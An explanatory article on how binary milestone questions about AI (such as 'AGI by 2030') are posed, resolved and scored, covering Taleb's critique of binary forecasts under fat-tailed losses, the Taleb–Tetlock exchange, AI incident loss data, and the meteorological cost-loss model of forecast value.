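# Yes/no milestone questions and the forecasting of AI outcomes

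## What AI forecasting questions ask and what decisions need

Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and expert panels collect probabilistic forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), such as when a system will reach some level of skill, how many jobs will disappear and whether a government will intervene. Much of this work uses binary milestone questions, which resolve yes or no according to whether a stated AI event happens by a stated date. Each forecast is a single probability, such as a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that matches people across most kinds of work) exists by 2030. Decision-makers often need more than that number, and how much more depends on the decision.

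### The forms of question

Kalshi is a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. In January 2024, it filed a contract called "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, according to the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024). Kalshi replaces "date" with a deadline. Such a contract pays a fixed sum if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so if the sum is a dollar, a price of 20 cents corresponds to a probability of about 20%. Polymarket runs a similar market, and Manifold runs one with play money. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million.

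Other questions ask for a date. Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can forecast without staking money, and cash prizes and accuracy rankings provide the incentive. By early December 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast on its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and their combined estimate was 15 April 2030. Metaculus displays a single date, but for date and numeric questions each forecaster enters a probability distribution, using a slider to shape a curve that can have several humps.

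A numeric question asks how large something will be. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* includes a question on the "percent change in the US employment levels" relative to 2025. In early December 2026 the median forecasts were a rise of 1% by 2027, a fall of 0.5% by 2030 and a fall of 4% by 2035. The Hub's main page shows only these medians, but a separate tool shows the spread among forecasters.

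In a multiple-choice question, exactly one of several options will occur, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute used something close to this form to ask about the social impact of AI in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists spread their probability over the levels of a scale that Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Experts on average put 35% on AI reaching Level 8, "technology of the century", by 2040. Electricity is also at that level.

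Conditional questions ask for a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens. Metaculus asks its employment question a second time, "conditional on AI benchmark stagnation", meaning that AI stays at roughly its 2026 level. The gap between the two answers roughly measures how much of the job loss forecasters attribute to further AI progress. A question can also combine forms. The expert panel's question on AGI asks for the probability that AGI arrives before 2100 and then, assuming it does, for the year.

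### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

Resolution means settling a question against its written criteria. The criteria matter because two questions with nearly the same title can be about different events. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a contract in a trading app, resolves yes if any company explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI; announcing an "AGI-like" system does not count. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus question and its criteria, requires among other things that one system reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges use text, images and audio to try to tell the machine from a person. The expert panel's version depends on whether more than half the panelists agree that AGI exists, meaning a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least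 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The answers differ widely. The contract on company announcements before 2030 stood at 71%. The Metaculus crowd, whose median is April 2030, gives a little under 50% for the same period. The median expert on the panel gave only a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. Different groups gave these answers at different times, so the wording cannot explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who quotes a figure for "AGI by 2030" without the question's criteria leaves out most of what the figure refers to.

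Criteria can also exclude an event that an ordinary reader would think qualifies. In the spring of 2026, the same panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension did not count because both models had already been released.

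A forecaster's answer to a milestone question can differ from their view of AI progress. *UK Ransomware forecasts* discusses a question about whether the public leaderboard of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks for AI models, would show a score of 30% by August 2025. One participant thought it 95% likely that a capable enough model would exist by then, but put only 45% on the question as written because they feared that nobody would update the leaderboard. The 45% was therefore largely a judgement about leaderboard upkeep. Platforms also annul questions that nobody can settle fairly. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical rate of annulment on Metaculus at about 8%.

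Once questions have resolved, a platform can check the forecasts for calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of events given a 70% probability occur. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. For example, about 30% of yes/no questions on Metaculus resolve yes, so a person who answered 30% to every one of them would look well calibrated but would not help anyone tell which events were more likely. A good forecaster must also give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not, and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) instructs its AI forecasters to aim for both.

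The Brier score rewards both at once. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, and lower is better. The 20% forecast of AGI by 2030 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if AGI arrives by then and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. If the true chance is 20%, the forecaster's expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she had exaggerated to 40%, her expected score would be 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.20, which is worse.

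A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get the best expected score by answering honestly, and some natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the correct outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster predicting whether a fair die will land on six averages 0.80 by saying 5% and only 0.72 by saying the true 17%.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, and one who answers 30% to every question on Metaculus would score about 0.21. Bosse and colleagues tested AI models on 1,499 automatically generated questions about the last months of 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134.

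The score on one forecast is weak evidence of its quality. If AGI arrives by 2030, a 20% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64, but that won't prove the forecast was a mistake, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Bosse and colleagues make the general point that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions, and a short calculation gives a rough number. When the true chance is 70%, a 60% forecast has a Brier score only 0.01 worse on average than a 70% forecast, while the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across questions. The average difference reaches twice its standard error after roughly 340 independent questions.

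### Why yes/no questions became common

*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* notes that almost all yes/no questions on Metaculus ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Such questions predate the current interest in AI. Moore, Swift and colleagues published the question list from a geopolitical forecasting competition that began in 2011, and the first question asked whether the six-nation talks with North Korea would formally resume that year.

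Yes/no milestone questions are appealing partly because a named event and a deadline leave little room for argument afterwards. They also suit markets, where a buyer and a seller need a contract that ends with one of them being paid. Kalshi even turns quantities into yes/no questions. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025) lists a contract on whether any AI model will score above a given number on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, before a given date. The exchange can list many contracts from this one template by varying the number and the date.

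Short deadlines also allow quick scoring. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions in the autumn of 2025 and had resolved them by late January 2026. Given the arithmetic above, identifying a tournament's best forecasters takes hundreds of outcomes, and organizers can get that many within a season only if they ask questions that resolve quickly.

Forecasters are easy to compare when each has put a probability on the same event. Metaculus compares them with a "peer score". It takes the natural logarithm of the probability each person gave to what actually happened, then calculates how far each result is above or below everyone else's. The peer scores on any one question add up to zero.

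Numeric questions can share some of the advantages of yes/no questions. Metaculus applies the same logarithmic rule to full distributions, using the height of the forecaster's curve at the true value, and that rule is also proper. A question about US employment, which resolves on figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is probably easier to settle than one about AGI. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) describes a competition between AI forecasting programs that includes yes/no, numeric and multiple-choice questions. Yes/no questions are still easier to use, since a single probability takes less work to produce and report than a curve.

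Yes/no questions lose the advantage of resolving quickly when they ask about the milestones that attract the most attention. "AGI by 2030" cannot resolve no until 2030. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, who reviewed AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Metaculus cautions that its employment questions run longer than its usual ones, so its past accuracy is an uncertain guide.

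### A ministry with a 20% forecast

Suppose a labour ministry's advisers report a 20% chance of "AGI by 2030", and the ministry must decide this year how much money to put into a fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Even if the 20% is perfectly calibrated and everyone in the ministry agrees on the criteria for AGI, the minister cannot work out an amount from that forecast alone.

She does not know how many jobs are at risk. If the fund pays €10,000 a person, 50,000 displaced workers would require €500 million and two million would require €20 billion. A 20% chance of AGI is compatible with either number. Jobs could also be lost without AGI. One professional forecaster on Metaculus expected that if AI stopped getting much better, existing systems would still spread and eliminate some roles, though without much loss of employment overall.

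She does not know how fast the losses would come. The answer in 2030 would be no whether AGI arrived a month after the deadline or never. A yes would not settle the pace either, because employers take time to change. Another Metaculus forecaster points out that the number of workers who processed photographic film took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half, even though their technology was nearly obsolete. The medians on the Hub put most of the expected fall in US employment between 2030 and 2035, after the date in the ministry's question.

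She also does not know whether her own action would change the answer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, where they argue that a 20% chance of an event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given course of action would shift it. A national support fund will hardly change the date of AGI, but it might well change how many people are out of work two years later, particularly if it pays for retraining. The 20% forecast gives her no information about that effect.

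The case is hard because the ministry must choose the fund's size. If it only had to decide whether to open a fund of fixed size, one probability might be enough. One probability is enough for the weather forecaster's rule, which is to protect whenever the chance of damage exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

Three other kinds of forecast would each supply some of what is missing. A distributional forecast gives probabilities for every possible size or date of an outcome, so the minister could see the chance of more than 100,000 lost jobs, or more than a million. A conditional forecast would give her the expected job losses with the fund and without it. A payoff-weighted forecast weights each outcome, or each forecasting error, by how much harm it does to the person deciding. If an empty fund does more harm than an overfull one, an underestimate of job losses counts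 for more than an overestimate of the same size.

All three require more work from forecasters than a yes/no question does, and whether the extra work is worthwhile is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. The theory comes from decision analysis and from meteorology, where weather services have measured the value of forecasts to the people who use them. Experiments have tested how answers change with the form of the question. Other evidence comes from expert surveys on AI and from forecasting platforms, where some AI questions have already resolved.

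## Why the probability of an event does not give the expected loss

The minister with the 20% forecast might try to turn it into a budget by multiplying it by a cost. If she estimates that AGI would cost her fund €5 billion, she gets €1 billion. That is the expected loss, the average of all possible losses weighted by their probabilities, only if €5 billion is the average cost across all the ways AGI could turn out and the fund would lose nothing without AGI. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on risk and probability, argues that people who make this calculation tend to use the cost at the point where the event just counts as having happened. He has also calculated how large the resulting error can be.

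### The shortcut and its error

A forecast for the question "Will this hazard cause more than $10 billion in losses this year?" is an exceedance probability, the chance that a quantity is larger than a given threshold, K, which here is $10 billion. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) compares two quantities that people confuse once they have that probability.

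The expected payoff above K is the sum of all losses larger than K, each weighted by its probability. Here "payoff" covers harm as well as gain. If f(x) is the probability density of a loss of size x, the expected payoff is the integral of x·f(x) from K upwards. The shortcut is to multiply K by the probability of passing K, which assumes that the loss is exactly $10 billion in every year that passes the threshold.

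The shortcut is exact if the payoff is the same however far the outcome is past the threshold. Taleb's examples include casino bets, the result of a referendum and whether a single patient survives. It fails for war deaths, the depth of a recession or the sales of a new product.

Dividing the expected payoff by the shortcut cancels the probability and leaves the average loss in the years that pass the threshold K, divided by K. The size of the error therefore depends on how far losses exceed K on average in those years, which the yes/no question does not measure.

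When a quantity is thin-tailed, as under a bell curve, large values become rare so quickly that a year above a high threshold is nearly always only just above it. Taleb calculates that the average value above the threshold is about 1.4 times the threshold when the chance of exceeding it is one in ten, 1.14 times when it is one in a hundred, and 1.06 times when it is one in ten thousand. This ratio tends to 1 as the threshold rises, so the shortcut of treating the threshold as the size of the loss works best for the rarest events.

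A power law behaves differently. Here the chance that a loss exceeds x shrinks in proportion to x^(−α), where α is the tail index. If α is 2, a loss twice as large is four times as rare, and this holds at every scale. A distribution in which extreme values carry much of the total has a fat tail, and the smaller α is, the fatter the tail. Given that losses have passed K, the chance that they also pass some larger x is (K/x)^α. Adding up those chances for every x above K gives the average overshoot, K/(α − 1), as long as α is greater than 1. The average loss past the threshold is then

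K + K/(α − 1) = K × α/(α − 1),

and the ratio of the expected payoff to the shortcut is α/(α − 1). For a pure power law, the ratio is the same at every threshold. For a distribution that follows a power law only among its large values, the ratio approaches α/(α − 1) as K rises. At the tail index of about 1.16 that corresponds to the "80/20 rule", under which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, the ratio is just over 7. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

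Suppose three worlds each have a 5% chance per year of losses above $10 billion, and losses beyond that point follow a power law with a different tail index in each world.

| Tail index α | Average loss in a year past $10bn | Expected loss from such years, per year | Yearly chance of passing $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15bn | $0.75bn | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1.5 | $30bn | $1.5bn | about 1 in 630 |
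| 1.1 | $110bn | $5.5bn | about 1 in 250 |

The shortcut gives 5% of $10 billion, or $0.5 billion, in every row. A forecaster who says 5% is perfectly calibrated and has the same expected Brier score in all three worlds. But if an insurer offered to cover all losses in such years for $1 billion a year, a government that cared only about the average loss would refuse where α is 3 and accept where it is 1.5 or 1.1.

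The government would need many years of experience to tell which value of α applied. Among years when losses pass the threshold, half end with a loss under $13 billion if α is 3, and under $19 billion if α is 1.1. The average of $110 billion when α is 1.1 comes from a few enormous years, and losses exceed that average only about once in 280 years.

The gap widens if harm grows faster than the loss. If harm rises with the square of the loss, the ratio becomes α/(α − 2), which is 3 when the tail index α is 3 and infinite when it is 1.5 or 1.1.

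Taleb also uses the ratio to question a well-known finding in psychology, that people overestimate the chances of rare hazards such as tornadoes and botulism. Someone asked about a hazard may be thinking of how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. With a tail index of 1.1, a person who treated a 1% event as though it had an 11% chance would estimate the expected harm correctly. Taleb shows that this explanation is possible but reports no experiment that tests it.

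### When the probability falls and the danger rises

The probability and the expected payoff can move in opposite directions, even when the distribution is not a power law. Taleb's example uses the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve with spread σ. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) classes the lognormal as neither thin-tailed nor fat-tailed.

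Taleb holds the average fixed, sets the threshold at the average, and increases σ. When σ is 0.5, the chance of passing the threshold is about 40%, and the expected payoff from outcomes above it is about 0.60 of the average. When σ is 1.5, the chance falls to 23% but the expected payoff rises to 0.77 of the average, because the outcomes that pass the threshold are much larger. Their mean is about 3.4 times the overall average, up from 1.5 times. As σ grows without limit, the chance approaches zero and the expected payoff approaches the full average. Taleb compares this to venture capital, where a riskier project is less likely to succeed but pays more if it does.

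The result depends on the threshold. If the threshold is ten times the average, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.5 lifts the chance of passing it from under one in a million to about 1.1%, so probability and payoff rise together. A yes/no question is therefore more likely to mislead about the direction of a risk when its threshold is near the average than when it is extreme. The overall average stays the same by construction, so the change matters mainly to someone who bears only the large losses, such as a reinsurer or a government that steps in after disasters.

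Taleb's best-known practical case is the hedge that the bank Morgan Stanley set up against a "collapse" in real estate in 2007, before the US housing market fell. In Taleb's account, the bank bought one put option, a contract that pays out when a price falls below a fixed level, and sold two others with lower levels. As an invented example, suppose an index of house prices stands at 100, and the bank buys a put at 90 and sells puts at 80 and 70. Ignoring what the contracts cost, the bank earns 10 if the index falls to 80. If it falls to 60, the bank receives 30 and pays out 20 and 10, so it breaks even. If it falls to 40, the bank receives 50, pays out 40 and 30, and loses 20. A forecast that prices would fall by more than 10% is correct in all three cases. Morgan Stanley was right about the crisis but lost $10 billion on the hedge because prices fell further than its position allowed for.

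The same thing can happen to a fund that bets on calm markets. Taleb imagines one that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of the day's price move, and that forecasts an average move below 1. In a week with five moves of 1 and two days without a move, the average is 0.71 and the fund gains 2. In a week with one move of 5 and six days without a move, the average is also 0.71, so the forecast is still correct, but the fund loses 18. He offers this as a simplified version of what happened to XIV, an exchange-traded product that went bust in February 2018.

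These cases show that someone can make a correct yes/no forecast and still make a ruinous decision, but they do not show how often that happens. Morgan Stanley's mistake lay as much in the design of its position as in any forecast. This fits Taleb's view that risk management is mostly about changing one's exposure and much less about forecasting well.

### The exchange between Taleb and Tetlock

Taleb had written about the difference between fixed and varying payoffs since his 1997 book on option trading. He and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, later applied it to forecasting tournaments. Their paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013), contrasts "binaries", which pay a fixed amount, with "vanilla" exposures, whose payoffs vary. They wrote that most real exposures are vanilla, that binaries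 capture them poorly, and that hedging one with the other can be disastrous. Binaries are, however, mathematically tractable and largely unaffected by extreme events.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) accepted in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that forecasters can estimate the probability that a variable will exceed a threshold even when they cannot estimate its average, which they thought explained why so many people forecast yes/no outcomes. But they called such probabilities essentially useless for managing risk, because insurers hedge against the average loss beyond a threshold. They described the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks as a "masquerade".

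In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments never had that purpose. The US intelligence community sponsored them to improve its analysts' probability judgements, which required questions that would resolve soon enough to give feedback. The organizers chose questions about events that experts had given a 10% to 90% chance, such as whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013. On more than 400 questions over four years, the superforecasting team's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, including intelligence analysts who had access to classified information and traded in a prediction market. Tetlock and colleagues compare Taleb's dismissal to rejecting a treatment that improves eyesight by 30% because the patient still cannot see predators miles away.

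Tetlock and colleagues mainly argue that forecasters and policymakers have separate jobs. Forecasters try to tell real threats from harmless ones as accurately as possible, and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer threats. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical curves that roughly match the accuracy of superforecasters and ordinary forecasters. To catch half of the real threats, policymakers must accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases if they rely on superforecasters and in 31% if they rely on ordinary forecasters. To catch 99%, they must accept 90% and 96%, respectively. Greater accuracy helps at every point, but on these curves it lowers the false alarm rate by only six percentage points for the policymakers Taleb has in mind, who can tolerate almost no misses.

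Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution depends on probabilities, even when its advocates do not state any. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had limited their call for precaution to systemic risks, which multiply as an epidemic does, and had acknowledged that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues see no way to decide which claims are frivolous without judging how likely the feared outcome is. Otherwise anyone with a worst-case story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 was 10% rather than 1%.

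They concede that the benefit of their training methods probably falls toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had yet tested superforecasters on extreme risks. They also agree that assessing the death toll of a war between China and the US, for example, calls for continuous probability distributions and for scoring rules that reflect what the decision-maker stands to lose.

*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) denies that the 2013 paper called the two approaches complementary. The 2013 abstract supports this denial, since it emphasizes the danger of substituting one for the other. *The Probability Conflation* also examines the reverse calculation, from a probability to a size. In the world with a tail index of 1.1, losses have a 1% yearly chance of passing $43 billion and a 0.5% chance of passing $81 billion, so an error of half a percentage point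 in the probability produces an error of $38 billion in the size. With a tail index of 3, the two sizes are $17 billion and $22 billion. The fatter the tail, the larger the error in size that a small error in probability produces, and the error in size can be infinite.

Finally, they asked whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would ever make a practical difference. It would if some action were worth taking at 17% but not at 15%, which is the kind of decision the weather forecaster's rule covers.

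The formula from the worked example settles part of the dispute. For a power-law tail with α above 1, the expected loss from years past the threshold is

probability × K × α/(α − 1).

For any fixed tail index, the expected loss is proportional to the probability, so the president who moves from 1% to 10% should expect ten times the loss. Taleb and colleagues therefore overstate their case in the 2023 reply when they write that skill at predicting the probability provides no information about the expected payoff. But moving from 15% to 17% raises the expected loss by only 13%, whereas learning that the tail index is 1.1 and not 1.5 multiplies it by 3.7. For a hazard with a fat tail, much of the effort spent on forecasting the probability would be better spent on estimating the tail.

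### How well anyone can estimate the tail

Taleb's alternative is also difficult to apply, because fat tails make the expected loss hard to estimate too. Taleb and colleagues reported in a 2020 paper that, for a power law close to the 80/20 rule, the average of 100 trillion observations is about as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. Pasquale Cirillo, who wrote the section on fat tails in the survey *Forecasting* (2020), cites Taleb's rule of thumb that quantities with a tail index of 2.5 or less are unpredictable in practice. Two of the three worlds in the table have a tail index below 2.5. The $5.5 billion in the table's last row is calculated correctly, but no government could have learned it by averaging its past losses.

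Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo recommend estimating the tail index α instead of the average, since estimates of α converge much faster. They point out that the Netherlands builds its dykes for extreme sea levels, some higher than any on record, and that engineers estimate these levels by modelling the tail.

Even the tail index α is hard to estimate precisely from a few dozen losses. If losses follow an exact power law and are independent of one another, the standard error of the usual estimate of α is about α divided by the square root of the number of observations. Suppose the true α is 1.5, so that the average loss above a threshold is 3 times the threshold. With 24 large losses on record, the 95% range for α runs from about 0.9 to 2.1, and the ratio could be anywhere from 1.9 to infinity. With 150 losses, the range for α is about 1.26 to 1.74, and the ratio lies between 2.3 and 4.8.

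An analyst also can't simply use the best guess for α. If α is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.9, the average ratio is about 6.6, more than twice the ratio of 3 at the midpoint, 1.5. Taleb proves that, in general, uncertainty about the tail index widens the gap between the expected payoff and the shortcut.

Data on cyberattacks illustrate this. Earlier research had found only 24 cyber catastrophes in about 30 years. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) added smaller events by using an AI model to sort through insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. It found more than 150 incidents that each hit several organizations, and used the number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss. A power law fitted well. Events ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.74, so if the same pattern held at every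 size, the average loss would be infinite.

But the lognormal distribution, and a power law that falls off faster at very large sizes, fitted slightly better on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Both have finite averages. The claims data are therefore compatible with either an infinite expected loss or a large finite one, depending on how likely events larger than any in the sample are. Henderson and colleagues used the pure power law to explore the worst case and estimated that an event 100 times the largest in their data, or about $200 billion, would happen every 206 years on average. The standard deviation of that estimate across their 10,000 resamplings of the data was 621 years.

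They take some comfort from the result, since insurers have survived natural disasters of similar size. This is close to the shortcut, because it treats the loss at the threshold as the size of the catastrophe. By their own extrapolation, an event ten times larger, about $2 trillion on the same scale, would happen once every 906 years, which makes it less than five times as rare.

### Whether AI losses have fat tails

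*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) studies how insurers could cover AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight. It says that if little is done about extreme risks, losses "could become heavy-tailed", with rare and severe events making up most of the expected loss. Nobody has established that AI losses follow this pattern.

There is evidence that AI incidents are becoming less frequent per unit of use while the worst ones become more severe, somewhat as in Taleb's lognormal case. From 2023 to 2025 an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of AI use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. In 2022 a typical incident was an Air Canada chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it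 tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were filing wrongful-death suits over AI systems. Answers to a question about incidents per unit of use would show steady improvement over this period, even though the total number of incidents rose.

Trout and colleagues warn that the incident data are too noisy and cover too short a time to support strong conclusions. A few headlines about worsening losses are also weak evidence about how likely extreme losses are, because the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even when the distribution stays the same. Their stronger argument is that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause losses at thousands of firms at once, and insurers cannot rely on those losses to average out. Past data may not help much either, because the length of the tasks that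 agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so a loss record from two years ago describes much weaker systems.

Modellers therefore have to estimate the tail of the distribution themselves. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests a method for an AI-run warehouse. It starts with the known distribution for older, non-AI robots and adds a small probability that the outcome comes from a fat-tailed distribution instead. Experts choose that probability and the fatness of the tail based on how prone they think AI is to rare failures, then revise both once real data arrive. This supports Tetlock's point about tacit probabilities, because for AI, the tail index that Taleb wants in place of a probability judgement is also a judgement for now.

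*R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing the consequences of using AI systems in business, has evaluators report the average loss beyond a threshold only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Otherwise, they describe stress scenarios, such as the failure of a component that many systems share, rather than invent a tail figure. A scenario has no probability attached, so it cannot give an expected loss, but it does indicate how large a loss could be.

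Some AI outcomes have an upper limit. A country cannot lose more jobs than it has, so the average number of displaced workers is finite and a power law cannot hold for arbitrarily large losses. Even within that limit, the labour ministry's two example bills differ by a factor of forty, which is far too much for the shortcut to work.

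## The cost-loss model and what weather services measured with it

A single probability is enough to settle some decisions. The weather forecaster's rule for when to protect comes from the cost-loss model, which describes someone who must either pay for protection or risk a loss. Meteorologists have used the model for decades to work out who gains from a forecast and by how much. It also shows what conditions a decision must meet for one probability to settle it.

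### When to protect

Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* uses a standard example, a road authority that must decide whether to grit the roads tonight. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on untreated roads, the delays and accidents cost L.

| | Ice forms | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Grit | C | C |
| Do not grit | L | 0 |

Gritting costs C for certain, and leaving the roads alone costs pL on average, where p is the chance of ice. Gritting is cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L, which is called the cost-loss ratio, r. An authority that pays €20,000 to grit and would lose €160,000 if untreated roads iced over has an r of 0.125, so it should grit on any night when the chance of ice is above 12.5%.

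The authority's decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below r. It sends the lorries out at 40% just as it does at 90%, so even a careful revision from 40% to 45% is worth nothing to it, but a revision from 11% to 14% leads it to send them.

David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model back to a 1922 article by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. In 1952 J. Thompson used it to criticize forecasts that give only a yes or no. In 1977 Allan Murphy compared what the same user could gain from the event's long-run frequency, a yes/no forecast and a probability. He and Richard Katz published a book on the economic value of forecasts in 1997. Richardson worked at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to much of Europe, and his 2000 paper applied the model to ECMWF's probability forecasts.

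### How much a warning is worth

The value of a yes/no warning depends on three frequencies that a weather service can calculate from its records. The base rate, s, is the share of days on which the event happens. The hit rate, H, is the share of those days that had a warning. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of days without the event that had a warning.

It is simplest to measure every cost as a fraction of L, so that protection costs r and an unprotected event costs 1. A user with no forecast knows only the base rate. Protecting every day costs r per day and never protecting costs s per day on average, so the better of the two costs min(r, s). A user with perfect forecasts protects only on the days when the event happens, which costs sr. A user who obeys the warnings pays r on every day with a warning and 1 on every event day without one, which comes to

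[Hs + F(1 − s)]r + (1 − H)s.

Relative economic value, V, is the saving from the warnings as a share of the saving from perfect forecasts:

V = [min(r, s) − F(1 − s)r + Hs(1 − r) − s] / [min(r, s) − sr].

Perfect forecasts have a V of 1. If V is 0, the user does as well with the base rate alone, and if V is negative, the user would do better ignoring the warnings.

When r equals s, the numerator becomes s(1 − s)(H − F) and the denominator becomes s(1 − s), so V = H − F. Richardson shows that this is the highest value the warnings have for any user. A user whose r equals the base rate loses the same amount by always protecting as by never protecting, so knowing the base rate doesn't help them choose, and they have the most to gain from a forecast.

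Suppose the event happens on 10% of days, the warnings catch 60% of events, and 10% of the other days have a false alarm. In 1,000 days there are 100 events, 60 with a warning and 40 without, and 90 false alarms. Suppose also that an unprotected event costs €100.

If protection costs €10 a day, r is 0.1. Always protecting costs €10,000 over the period, and so does never protecting. Following the warnings costs €1,500 for 150 days of protection and €4,000 for the 40 missed events, a total of €5,500. Perfect forecasts would cost €1,000. The warnings save €4,500 of a possible €9,000, so V is 0.5, which equals H − F.

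Other users would lose money by obeying the same warnings. If protection costs €2, always protecting costs €2,000, but obeying the warnings costs €4,300 because of the missed events, so V is about −1.3. If protection costs €50, never protecting costs €10,000 and obeying the warnings costs €11,500, so V is −0.3.

The warnings help only users whose r is between about 0.05 and 0.4, because only they have a reason to act differently when a warning comes. On days with a warning, the event happens 60 times in 150, or 40% of the time. On days without one, it happens 40 times in 850, or 4.7%. The yes/no warning is therefore equivalent to a forecast that only gives two probabilities, 40% and 4.7%. A user with an r of 0.5 should not protect even after a warning, and a user with an r of 0.02 should protect even without one.

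### Why a probability serves more users

Suppose the forecaster behind those warnings assigned each day a probability and warned whenever it was 25% or more. If every probability was perfectly calibrated, the 1,000 days might have divided as follows.

| Probability | Days | Events | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 35 | yes |
| 25% | 100 | 25 | yes |
| 10% | 350 | 35 | no |
| 1% | 500 | 5 | no |

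The totals are the same as before, but now each user can apply their own threshold. The user with an r of 0.5 protects only on the 50 days at 70%, and the user with an r of 0.02 protects on all 500 days at 10% or more.

| r | Cost with no forecast | Cost with warnings | Cost with probabilities | V of warnings | V of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | €2,000 | €4,300 | €1,500 | −1.3 | 0.28 |
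| 0.1 | €10,000 | €5,500 | €5,500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | €10,000 | €11,500 | €9,000 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The probabilities have some value for every r between 0.01 and 0.7. The user in the middle row gains nothing extra, because the forecaster's warning threshold already suited them. Moving that threshold would help one of the other two users and hurt the other.

A good forecast can be useless to someone who acts on it at the wrong threshold. Richardson examined ECMWF's six-day forecasts of unusually warm air over Europe in January and February 1998. A user with an r of 0.1 who acted whenever the probability reached 10% would have obtained 40% of the value of perfect forecasts. If the same user had waited for a probability above 50%, the forecasts would have been worth nothing. A decision-maker with an r of 0.1 makes the same mistake by treating a "20% chance" as "probably won't happen" and not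 acting.

### What the weather services found

Weather services run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions. They call this set of runs an ensemble, and use the share of runs in which an event happens as its probability. The same computing power could produce a single, more detailed forecast instead, and from the late 1990s weather services used relative economic value to compare the two.

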